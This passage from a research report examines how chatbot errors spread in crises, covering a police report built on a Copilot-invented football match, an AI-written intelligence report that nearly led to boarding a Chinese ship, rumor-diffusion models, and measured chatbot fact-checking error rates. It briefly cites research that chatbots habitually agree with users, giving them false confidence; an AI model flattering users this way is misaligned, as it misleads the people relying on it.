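When the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee questioned the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the match, he denied that the police had used AI and attributed the mistake to an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee to correct this, saying he had just learned that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that many employers provide with their office software. Within days the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she no longer had confidence in him, and he retired that week.

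This is a case of complete source loss. The organization that had published the claim couldn't say where it came from, and its head, Guildford, gave Parliament a wrong account in what he described as good faith. A look at the fixture records was enough to show that the match was fictitious, but the force didn't find out that a chatbot had invented it until January, more than two months after the match in Birmingham.

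The case also differs from those on X in that there was no information gap. European football is one of the best-documented subjects on the web, the supposed match was in the past, and the police had weeks to prepare. Anybody who looked up West Ham's results would have found the error in a few minutes. Nobody thought to check, probably because a list of a club's past matches doesn't look like something that could be invented. The error came out only after the supporters had stayed at home, when MPs pressed the force about its evidence and the police inspectorate reviewed it.

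The West Ham match that Copilot invented was only one part of the case for banning the supporters. The case relied more on violence around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024, and Dutch police disputed parts of that account as well. The chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, found that the force had shown confirmation bias, meaning it had looked for evidence to support a conclusion it already favored. If he is right, the invented match went unchecked because it supported that conclusion, and someone might well have checked the fixture list if the chatbot's answer had contradicted it.

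### The Chinese ship

The most alarming case comes from the 2026 war with Iran, and all public knowledge of it traces back to one CNN story. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on September 18, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

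The report began with an analyst at Special Operations Command, the headquarters for American special forces. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the fullest account of the sequence, explains that the analyst gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with intercepted communications from classified databases and produced the false conclusion that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard-format intelligence report, and sent it out.

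The second use of AI deserves as much attention as the first because the formatting turned a sentence on one analyst's screen into a document of the kind commanders are used to trusting. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an article for the shipping news site gCaptain, also says that the familiar format seems to have made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A human writer has to find a source for each line and might have noticed that one was missing, but here software did that part of the work, whereas in Birmingham a person had to do the copying.

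Forces then began to prepare an interception. CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode, none of whom it named, and they did not all vouch for the same things. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's paragraphs at length, which makes it possible to separate them:

| Claim | Support in CNN's text |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
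| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military planes were in the air | One of those two, and one other source |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| Officials looked into the report just before the operation and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo | CNN's own narration, with no number of sources |

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying and did not specify where it was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which carries AFP's version. Ynet notes that it is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.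 Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and no official has confirmed or denied the story in any of these accounts.

It is also unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. "Misidentified" could mean that it invented a cargo, attached a true intercept about another ship to this one, or read an ambiguous manifest entry, perhaps a machine part with both civilian and military uses, in the most alarming way. These errors would call for different remedies. A more cautious model might have abstained if it lacked a fact, but a model can confuse two ships even when it has every relevant document. It is not public whether the analyst's question already mentioned a weapons program.

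The judgment of how close the mistake came to causing a war comes from one anonymous source and depends on how China would have responded to a boarding that never happened. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* takes the calmer view that, because officials caught the mistake in time, it only wasted resources. Both views can be true. The boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but no one knows whether it would have led to fighting.

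### How the story changed in the retelling

The news coverage of the ship is a small example of how details change as a claim passes from one writer to the next. CNN reported that officials discovered the problem when they examined the analyst's work. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, published within hours, a special operations command analyst finds that AI had generated the report. This version credits the analyst who made the mistake with catching it, which would give readers the impression that the system of checks had worked at the level of the individual analyst.

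The number of sources behind each claim also varied between outlets. In CNN's report, the claims about the boarding party and the planes in the air had one source in common. The Jerusalem Post attributes the claim about the planes to "the two other sources." Ynet attributes both claims to all four sources, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A one-line summary attached to the Straits Times article states that an analyst misidentified the cargo and leaves out the chatbot, although the article itself gets this right. Someone who read only the summary would attribute the mistake to human error.

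This is normal when outlets quickly rewrite another outlet's exclusive, and these outlets all named CNN, so a careful reader can compare their versions with the original. Readers of the intelligence report had no such way to check it against its source.

### Why nobody checked earlier

The officials who stopped the boarding checked the source material behind the finished report. What prompted them is not public. It may have been the size of the decision, since a commander about to put armed people on a Chinese ship has a strong reason to ask how anyone knows what is on board. If so, they caught the error because it was so consequential, and a more routine mistake in the same format, about a fuel depot or a shipping company's ownership, might have stayed in the files. The police report in Birmingham was closer to that routine kind of document.

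The analyst had not compared the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest it was supposed to rest on. Research on chatbot use suggests why people skip this check. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research which found that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results or applying their own judgment, and follow the model even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender." A Princeton paper from February 2026 found that chatbots' habit of agreeing with their users gives people false confidence and keeps them from moving beyond what they already believed. Neither study examined this analyst, who may have been under great time pressure. People with professional training in weighing sources might do better than the average user, or worse if they have hundreds of items to get through and the chatbot has been right about the last fifty.

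The organization gave the analyst little help. Schuler, citing CNN, writes that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the output. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before, but without details on how often or how serious they were. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the military's adoption of AI, and The Jerusalem Post quotes a memo promising to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models "at all classification levels."

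The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require its systems to be traceable. The ship report did not meet that requirement, because officials had to investigate to learn that AI had written it. Naming the chatbot at the top of the report and attaching the analyst's question and the manifest would have given the first recipient a reason to recheck the answer, though it would not have made the answer more accurate. Somebody found that reason only when the planes were already in the air.

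## How far and how fast false claims travel

The false report about the Chinese ship stopped with the officials who checked it. A false claim that reaches the public can keep spreading for hours or days. How far it spreads depends on how many people haven't heard it and how long the others keep repeating it. Mathematicians have modeled this since the 1960s, and researchers have measured it on Twitter, now X. Hardly any of those measurements cover chatbot errors, so the argument about chatbots has to rely on the modeling and on data about rumors that people started.

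### The Daley–Kendall model

Allport and Postman's formula concerns how much rumor a situation produces, but it does not follow a rumor over time. In 1965 the mathematicians Daryl Daley and David Kendall published a model that does, which they adapted from the mathematics of epidemics. They divided a population into people who have not heard the rumor (a share x), people who are spreading it (y) and people who have heard it but no longer pass it on (z). The three shares add up to 1, and people meet at random. When a spreader meets someone who hasn't heard the rumor, that person becomes a spreader too. When a spreader meets someone who already knows it, the spreader concludes that it is old news and stops. If β is the rate at which people meet, then

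dx/dt = −βxy

dy/dt = βxy − βy(y + z)

The first equation makes the unaware share shrink as spreaders reach people. The second adds the new spreaders and subtracts those who stop.

Since y + z equals 1 − x, the second equation simplifies to dy/dt = βy(2x − 1), so spreaders increase in number as long as more than half the population is unaware. Dividing this equation by the first removes time and leaves dy/dx = 1/x − 2. At the start almost everyone is unaware and almost nobody is spreading, and integrating from there gives

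y = 2(1 − x) + ln x

The rumor ends when y returns to zero, which happens when x = e^(2(x−1)). One solution is x = 1, which means the rumor never started. The other is x ≈ 0.203, so about 20% of people never hear the rumor and about 80% do.

The same formula shows that spreaders are most numerous when x is one half, where y is 1 − ln 2, or about 31%. *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models* (Lebensztayn and Rodriguez, 2025) proves that the peak approaches this value as the population grows, even when people meet at random. The 20% figure also holds for a variant by Maki and Thompson, in which only the person who starts the conversation loses interest. According to *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (Ben-Ari, Lebensztayn and Santos, 2025), Maki and Thompson first estimated that about 24% would stay unaware, and a later proof corrected this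 to 20.3%.

A disease dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. Ducasse (2026) explains in *Propagation of opinions on a network* that a rumor in this model has no such threshold. It spreads no matter how few people start it, because at first nearly everyone a spreader meets has not heard it yet. For the same reason, its final reach hardly depends on how many people started it.

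A rumor spreads widely sooner when more people start it. Early on, the number of spreaders grows exponentially at the rate β. If each spreader has one conversation an hour about the subject, their number doubles roughly every 42 minutes. A rumor that starts with one person in a million takes about nine hours to reach the point where 1% of the population is spreading it, while one that starts with a thousand people in a million takes a little over two.

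The 80% figure depends on the assumption that spreaders always stop when they meet someone who already knows the rumor. Ducasse's model has separate rates for adopting the rumor and for stopping. If spreaders are half as likely to stop, about 94% of people hear the rumor, and if they are twice as likely to stop, about 58% do. Real people also talk mostly to neighbors and friends. In Ducasse's version for a network of communities, the rumor travels outward like a wave, and simulations suggest that it can settle in separate bubbles when people stop because they notice that distant communities already know it.

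### Adding a chatbot

A small extension, meant only as an illustration, shows what a chatbot could do to such a rumor. Suppose that people who haven't heard the false claim also ask a chatbot about the subject, at a rate α. With probability p the chatbot gives them the false claim, and they start to spread it. Otherwise it gives them a correct answer, and they never spread the claim. A spreader who meets one of these correctly informed people stops, as with anyone else who already knows about the matter. The equations become

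dx/dt = −βxy − αx

dy/dt = βxy + pαx − βy(1 − x)

Mathematicians have studied related models. *On the behaviour of a rumour process with random stifling* (2010) models a rumor that some people hear but never pass on. In *A process of rumor scotching on finite populations* (2014), people who have stopped spreading a rumor try to stop others. The harder they try, the more people never hear the rumor, at least when it spreads slowly.

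Two limiting cases have exact answers. If nobody asks the chatbot (α = 0), about 80% of people hear the claim, as before. If people ask the chatbot but never talk to each other (β = 0), everyone eventually gets an answer, and a share p hears the claim. A chatbot can therefore increase or reduce the share of people who hear a claim, depending on p.

Between these extremes, the equations have to be solved numerically. The table is for a population in which one person in a thousand starts out spreading the claim and an unaware person asks the chatbot once for every ten conversations.

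| Chatbot | Share of people who hear the false claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Always correct | 7% |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 37% |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 61% |
| Wrong 60% of the time | 81% |

A chatbot that is always right nearly stops the rumor, because it reaches people before the spreaders do and leaves them fewer listeners. If the chatbot is wrong one time in ten, the claim reaches about five times as many people as it does with an always-right chatbot, since every wrong answer starts a new chain. That is still far fewer people than the claim would reach with no chatbot. With these numbers, a chatbot has to be wrong nearly 60% of the time before the claim spreads further than it would without one.

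The rates in this example are invented, and three of its assumptions matter in a crisis. The first is that a correct answer exists. In the first hours nobody may have published one, and the best a chatbot can do is abstain. In this model an abstention leaves the asker unaware, so the rumor would still reach 80% of people, though a real person who has just read that nothing is confirmed might be slower to repeat it. The second assumption is that people believe the chatbot, and the third is that every wrong answer contains the same false claim. If each answer named a different school as the place where the besieged hospital's patients had gone, the chatbot would start many small, contradictory rumors.

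### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known measurements of how real rumors spread come from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*. They took the rumors that six fact-checking organizations had investigated, searched Twitter for replies linking to the fact-checks, and traced those replies back to the original tweets. They collected about 126,000 cascades (unbroken chains of retweets from one original tweet) from 2006 to 2017, involving some three million people.

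False stories spread further and faster than true ones in every category. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The researchers estimated that people were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood, after adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity and other characteristics. The difference in spread was largest for political news and smaller for terrorism and natural disasters, which are closer to the crises this report covers.

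Automated accounts did not explain the gap, since they sped up true and false stories about equally, and Vosoughi and colleagues got the same result with and without them. They favor novelty as the explanation. They compared rumors with the tweets that a sample of users had seen in the previous 60 days and found the false rumors more novel. People also replied to false rumors with more surprise and disgust. If novelty does drive sharing, confabulations have an advantage, because no reliable outlet has published an invented detail and readers are unlikely to have seen it before. However, the study shows only that novelty and retweeting are correlated, and an invented evacuation notice may be novel without being surprising.

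*Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) found the opposite in a different sample. It used posts that ordinary users had checked in Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes, and estimated that misleading posts got about 37% fewer retweets than posts that were not misleading. Part of the reason may be that these users tended to check posts from influential accounts, while professional fact-checkers more often pick stories shared by less influential people. Vosoughi and colleagues had tested for selection bias by having three students investigate another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and they found nearly the same pattern. Their result therefore seems fairly reliable for rumors, meaning claims that people already treat as doubtful, but it does not show that a random false post spreads farther or faster than a random true one.

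True and false news probably spread by the same process. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) reports evidence that they differ mainly in how infectious they are, meaning how likely each person who sees an item is to pass it on. A general model like Daley and Kendall's is therefore a reasonable starting point for both.

*A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) traced Twitter users' replies to content that fact-checkers had assessed, covering Chile's mass protests of 2019 and the COVID-19 pandemic. False content took about two hours to engage 3,000 users, and true content took about six. This difference is smaller than the sixfold one in the American data, and part of it may come from people arguing with false claims, since replies can include objections.

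### How long a rumor stays unsettled

The speed of a false claim matters most relative to the time it takes to establish the facts. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016) measured that time in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*. Journalists on their team followed nine news events, including the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, a siege at a café in Sydney and the crash of a Germanwings airliner in the Alps. They picked out rumors from heavily retweeted tweets and marked the tweet, if any, that settled each one. The team analyzed 330 conversation threads, of which 159 concerned true rumors, 68 false ones and 103 unresolved ones.

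The median true rumor was settled in about two hours and the median false one in more than 14. A plausible reason is that one good source, such as a police announcement, can confirm a true rumor, while disproving a false one may require showing that something never happened. The real delays could be longer, because the journalists found a tweet that settled the matter for only 129 of the 227 rumors that turned out true or false, and some of the others may have been settled after the team stopped collecting tweets.

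A typical early tweet got a burst of retweets that faded in less than 20 minutes. In the *Charlie Hebdo* case, 96% of the retweets examined were of tweets about still-unverified rumors. People were most likely to retweet tweets that supported a rumor before it was resolved, and least likely to retweet denials, whether or not the denials were correct.

These data disagree with the later Twitter study on one point. Zubiaga and colleagues found that true rumors got somewhat more retweets than false ones before the facts were known. Their sample is small and consists of rumors that were already popular, so it can't overturn a result from 126,000 cascades. But the finding suggests that false news has less of an advantage in the first hours of a crisis, when true reports are just as new.

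News organizations usually posted confident statements with evidence attached, but some of these still turned into false rumors. A chatbot that searches the web during those hours will find such posts, which show few signs of being unreliable.

### Three rumors after the Boston Marathon bombing

On April 15, 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured 264. For *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (2014), Starbird, Maddock and colleagues collected about 10.6 million tweets over the next six days. They studied three false rumors and sorted tweets into those that repeated a rumor and those that corrected it.

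| False rumor | Tweets repeating it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eight-year-old girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| Navy SEALs or private security agents carried out the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| The missing student Sunil Tripathi was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

An earlier study of the 2010 earthquake in Chile found about one correction for each tweet that affirmed a false rumor. The Boston study found far fewer, but it covered three hand-picked rumors and searched for tweets by keyword, so it would have missed corrections worded differently. Corrections usually rose shortly after the rumor, then faded while the rumor continued at a low level.

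The story about the girl grew from a true NBC News report that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later, a Twitter user wrote that the victim was a girl who had been running, and within minutes another user added a picture. A language model can make the same mistake when it has only partial information about an event and fills in the likely details.

The Tripathi rumor is the closest to the cases involving chatbots, because a false attribution to an organization set off its rapid spread. Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University, had been missing for a month. After the FBI published photographs of two suspects on April 18, some users thought one of them resembled him, and for several hours they posted one to three tweets a minute about it. At about 2:45 the next morning, two users wrote, incorrectly, that the Boston police had named the suspects, and one of them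 cited the police scanner. The volume jumped from 40 tweets in ten minutes to 4,690, and some traditional media outlets joined in.

Shortly before 7 a.m., the FBI named the real suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, and the false claims about Tripathi died down within a few hours. Corrections had already begun to overtake the claims, and gaps in the data make it hard to say how much of the decline the announcement caused. Tripathi had died weeks before the bombing.

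### What researchers have measured about AI-made content

These studies predate chatbots. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) is the largest comparison of AI-made and other misinformation. It covers 82,076 posts on X that received a Community Note rated helpful between January 2023 and January 2025. A language model read the notes and found 6,024 (7.3%) that described the post as AI-generated. After controlling for topic, tone, type of media and account size, these posts got about 16% more reposts and 19% more likes than other misleading posts.

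That result is weak evidence about confabulation, because most of the AI-made posts carried a picture or a video. Only 12.6% of them, about 760 of the study's more than 82,000 posts, had no media attached, and some of those linked to a fake image or clip. The study gives no separate estimate for text. The AI-made posts also seem to differ from confabulations in content. They were more often entertainment than the other posts, and a language model rated 77% of them hardly believable, compared with 62% of the others. An invented statement from a hospital, by contrast, is dull and easy to believe. Text is also at a disadvantage, because posts with images got 30% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with videos got 46% more.

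The method also misses AI errors unless someone writes a note that mentions AI. If a user posts a chatbot's sentence without naming the chatbot, other users will probably correct the claim without knowing its source, and the study will count it as ordinary misinformation.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) also concentrates on pictures, using more than 150,000 pairs of posts and notes, all involving images or videos. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among the most viral 1% of posts as among all posts in the sample, and AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common. The attention consisted more of likes than of reposts and replies. AI-made videos waited a median of 11.3 hours for their first note, about two hours longer than real footage with a false caption.

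*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) reports that on Reddit, images flagged as both AI-made and misleading spread in groups of about 27 posts on average, compared with fewer than three for misleading images that were not AI-made. This evidence is weak because software assigned both labels, and the labels for misleading content matched a human reviewer's only about 80% of the time. The paper also reports that these groups formed unusually long chains, but when the researchers did not know which post a repost came from, they linked it to the one before it, which produces long chains however the images actually spread.

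Nobody has measured how far chatbots' text errors spread compared with other false text. A researcher could start with errors known to come from a chatbot, such as Grok's incorrect public replies, and match each with a false claim that a person posted about the same event at about the same time. This method would miss errors that spread from private chats.

### Does the supply of false claims matter?

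Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that worry about generative AI's effect on misinformation is misplaced, because demand limits misinformation much more than supply does. False stories were cheap to produce and easy to find long before generative AI, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small and very active group consumes most of them, and its members tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. More supply would matter only if people wanted misinformation that they couldn't already find. Since attention is also finite, new falsehoods would mostly go unseen.

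The Daley–Kendall model supports part of this. In the model, a rumor's final reach hardly depends on how many people started it, so a hundred extra copies of an existing falsehood add little. This is a good argument against panic over mass-produced propaganda in peacetime.

The argument is much weaker in a crisis, because people then want something different. A partisan looking for damaging stories about an opponent can choose among thousands. A resident asking which school took in the hospital's patients wants the true answer, and no answer exists yet. This is the unmet demand that Simon and colleagues considered unlikely, except that it is a demand for facts, which a false answer can satisfy if it looks true. Supply is limited too, since nobody has made up a story about that school until the chatbot does. Extra supply also helps a rumor spread sooner. In the example above, the rumor reached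 1% of a population of one million about seven hours sooner with a thousand starters than with one, which is half the time that a typical false rumor stays unsettled.

Simon and colleagues set aside unintended errors by chatbots because the tools were changing so quickly, and added that they saw no "clear route" for such mistakes to spread and become a significant risk. Such mistakes have since spread by two routes, Grok's public replies and official documents like the West Midlands Police report. It is harder to say whether the risk is significant for society as a whole, since the best-documented cases are few and officials stopped the most serious of them. The researchers also point out that their evidence comes mainly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and the conditions for finding news in Gaza and Minab are very different.

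Two of the skeptics' points still hold. First, people may turn to established news more than usual in an emergency, as Altay and other researchers found in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. An air raid, however, may be over before good reporting appears. Second, a chatbot's invention may only replace some other false story that people would have spread anyway. After the Boston Marathon bombing, people posted more than 90,000 tweets about a runner who never existed, without any help from chatbots. The effect on total harm then depends on whether the invention is more specific, more believable or more dangerous to act on than the rumor it replaced, and nobody has tested that.

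### One model, thousands of answers

A chatbot can also make a false claim look better confirmed than it is. Listeners reasonably take a claim more seriously when several people report it, because independent witnesses rarely make the same mistake. But people who asked the same chatbot are not independent, so their mistakes are what statisticians call correlated errors.

Suppose a resident thinks the story about the school is as likely to be true as false, and that a source would report it 70% of the time if true and 30% of the time if false. One report raises the probability to 70%. Five independent reports raise it to almost 99%, because each multiplies the odds by 7/3. But if all five people got the story from the same chatbot, and it gives everyone the same answer, their reports count as one and the probability should stay at 70%.

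Ordinary rumors have this problem too. Starbird and colleagues note that information loses its link to its author, time and context as people retweet it. But a retweet is visibly a copy, whereas a chatbot tends to reword its answer each time. Five people may then hold the same false claim in five phrasings, which look much like separate accounts. When a chatbot contradicts itself, as Grok did about the airport, users at least have a chance to notice the error.

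Measurements based on reposts will understate the reach of a chatbot's mistakes. Vosoughi and colleagues count a new cascade each time someone posts a story independently, so if ten people post the same chatbot error and nobody retweets them, the data show ten cascades of one person each. If 10,000 people read the error in private chats and tell their families, none of that appears in the data.

The errors can also enter Community Notes, which are supposed to catch them. Chrysidis and colleagues found that people who write the notes increasingly cite AI tools as evidence, often by linking to a Grok reply or a shared chatbot conversation. Among notes about images that mentioned a particular AI system, 47% mentioned Grok, though some of their writers may have been identifying the tool that made the image. X publishes a note only when users who usually disagree both rate it helpful. This is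 a good safeguard against political bias, but it does not help if both of them checked the claim with the same chatbot.

Different chatbots can also make the same error, because they learn from much of the same text and may retrieve the same page. A reporter who hears about the school from five residents therefore has to ask how each of them knows. If all five asked a chatbot instead of watching the patients arrive, they may be only one source.

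## How often chatbots get crisis claims wrong

In the rumor model, a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten slows a false claim, and one that is wrong most of the time spreads it. Published error rates run from about 5% to 45%, but much of that range comes from differences between the tests. No published rate covers chatbots in general during the first hours of a war or disaster. The closest is the 31% error rate that DFRLab found for Grok's replies about one fake video of an airport.

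### Requests to Grok and Perplexity on X

The largest collection of real user questions comes from the platform X. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that users sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

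The researchers compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another significantly more often, 64.0% of the time.

This does not mean that Grok was wrong 45.5% of the time, because the fact-checkers make mistakes too. A simple model gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose there are three possible verdicts (true, false and mixed), that everyone errs independently, and that each error is equally likely to land on either wrong verdict. If a fact-checker is right with probability q, two of them agree with probability

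q² + (1 − q)²/2

If two fact-checkers err independently and each is right with probability q, they agree 64.0% of the time when q is about 79%. If Grok is right with probability b, it agrees with a fact-checker with probability bq + (1 − b)(1 − q)/2, which equals 54.5% when b is about 65%. On these assumptions, Grok was wrong on about 35% of the posts and a fact-checker on about 21%. These figures are only illustrative, because fact-checkers who share a blind spot would not err independently.

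The gap has since shrunk. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a September 2026 version of the same study, which counts 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 posts rated by three professional fact-checkers. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The same arithmetic now gives about 73% for Grok and 75% for the fact-checkers. The gap shrank partly because the fact-checkers agreed with one another less often, and shifts of a few points are unsurprising with samples of 100 or 188 posts. The newer figures should replace the older ones, which commentators still quote, but matching a fact-checker is less impressive when fact-checkers disagree with one another on about two posts in five.

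Disagreements between the two bots also give a minimum error rate without relying on human judges. When both bots rated the same post, they gave the same verdict 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so at least one was wrong. Their average error rate on the posts they both rated was therefore at least half of 13.6%, or 6.8%. The true rate is probably well above that, since the bots can also be wrong together.

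### The comparison with Community Notes

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots' ratings with Community Notes. Citing an earlier version of the study, Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that the bots mostly agreed with notes that called a post misleading, but rated 21% to 28% of such posts true.

Wack and Warren's data from early 2026 suggest a similar figure for Grok. They took a 10% random sample of the replies posted in January and February that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true." Removing deleted posts and replies left 19,042 posts, of which Grok had called 51.4% true and the rest false. Notes were displayed under 1.6% of the posts it called true and 7.0% of those it called false, or roughly 160 and 650 posts. Of the posts with notes, Grok had therefore called about 20% true.

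Not all of those were mistakes. X displays only notes that call a post misleading, and a post can mislead without stating anything false. Wack and Warren examined the displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true and found that 37% concerned framing, missing context, old information or side details rather than the central claim. Excluding these cases lowers the share from about 20% to about 12%. Few of Grok's verdicts could have come from a note, since only 55 of the 968 noted posts displayed one before a user first asked Grok.

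Comparisons with notes test only a small part of what Grok does. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, 3.3% displayed a note, as did 3.0% of those about war and geopolitics. The comparisons also miss cases where Grok calls a true post false, because X has no way to display a note confirming that a post is accurate. Grok in effect made this error when it wrongly placed the Gaza photograph in Yemen.

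Chatbots may also be weakening Community Notes, the benchmark for their accuracy. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch on X, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a drop in proposed notes, but did not take this as proof that Grok was responsible.

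### Whether people believe the verdicts

Errors matter more if people believe them. In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading a chatbot's fact-check changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when it was labeled as Perplexity's.

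This helps when the verdict is right. The experiment did not separately estimate the harm from wrong fact-checks, but there is little reason to think a fluent wrong verdict is much less persuasive. The party split also shows why losing the source matters, since some readers judge a claim by the chatbot's name.

### Tests with known falsehoods

NewsGuard, which tested chatbots on the Pravda network's claims, also audits chatbots regularly. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten false claims in circulation and ask every chatbot about each one in three styles: neutral, leading and malicious.

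In the best-known result, chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Other audits from the same series make the rise look less steady.

| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

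According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the share of false answers was 20% that month, hardly more than in August 2024, and it then jumped 15 points in a single month. Each audit tests only ten claims, so one claim that fooled every chatbot in all three prompt styles would add ten points, and a month with harder claims can look like a trend. The June audit, which included claims about the war between Israel and Iran, found 94 false answers out of 330. Chatbots most often repeated the claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran.

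The fall in non-answers is steadier and probably real. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes it to web search, with chatbots now answering from whatever pages they find instead of citing their training cutoff or declining sensitive topics. The change increased both debunks and false answers, and NewsGuard's broader failure rate, which also counts non-answers, fell from 49% to 35% (NewsGuard, 2025).

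Whether chatbots got better or worse that year depends on how bad a false answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a non-answer does one unit of harm, a false answer does k units, and a debunk does none. Per 100 questions, the 2024 chatbots did 18k + 31 units of harm and the 2025 chatbots did 35k, so the later ones were worse if k is more than 31/17, or about 1.8. For a question about a celebrity's health, k may be close to 1. It is surely far higher for a question about which road out of a besieged town is open, because a person given a false answer may start driving instead of asking someone else.

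Later results are somewhat better than that August peak. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that more than 28% of answers from 11 chatbots were false in January 2026. In August 2026 NPR published the test in which Huo and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots rejected about 75% of the falsehoods on average.

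A NewsGuard audit from the same month, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), agrees closely. It found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Refusing to discuss a censored subject is a different problem from inventing facts. It also differs from admitting that nobody has confirmed a report, although both responses count as non-answers.

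### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested chatbots with questions about news and current affairs, rather than with claims that somebody doubted or knew to be false, as in the tests above. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

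EBU (2025) found at least one significant issue in 45% of the chatbot answers. Problems with sources affected 31%, and major accuracy issues affected 20%. The 20% figure comes closest to measuring confabulation, but it is too broad because it covers outdated information, such as the name of a former minister, as well as invented details.

Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. In the BBC's own results, the share was about half for Gemini and about a third for each of the other assistants. The overall share in the BBC's results fell to 37%, from 51% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU and BBC caution that the 45% found across all 22 broadcasters can't be compared directly with the earlier study's 51%.

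The October 2025 study does not seem to have been repeated in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers the EBU's call for rules on AI news at a United Nations event in Geneva that July, still uses the October 2025 figures. The article also cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

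### Why the figures do not fit on one scale

As the table shows, averaging these results would not give a meaningful figure for how often chatbots are wrong.

| Test | Questions | What counted against the chatbot | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues, 100 posts, 2025 | What X users asked about posts | A rating different from a fact-checker's | 45.5% for Grok, 42.3% for Perplexity |
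| EBU and BBC, 2025 | News questions | Any significant issue | 45% |
| The same study | News questions | A major accuracy issue | 20% |
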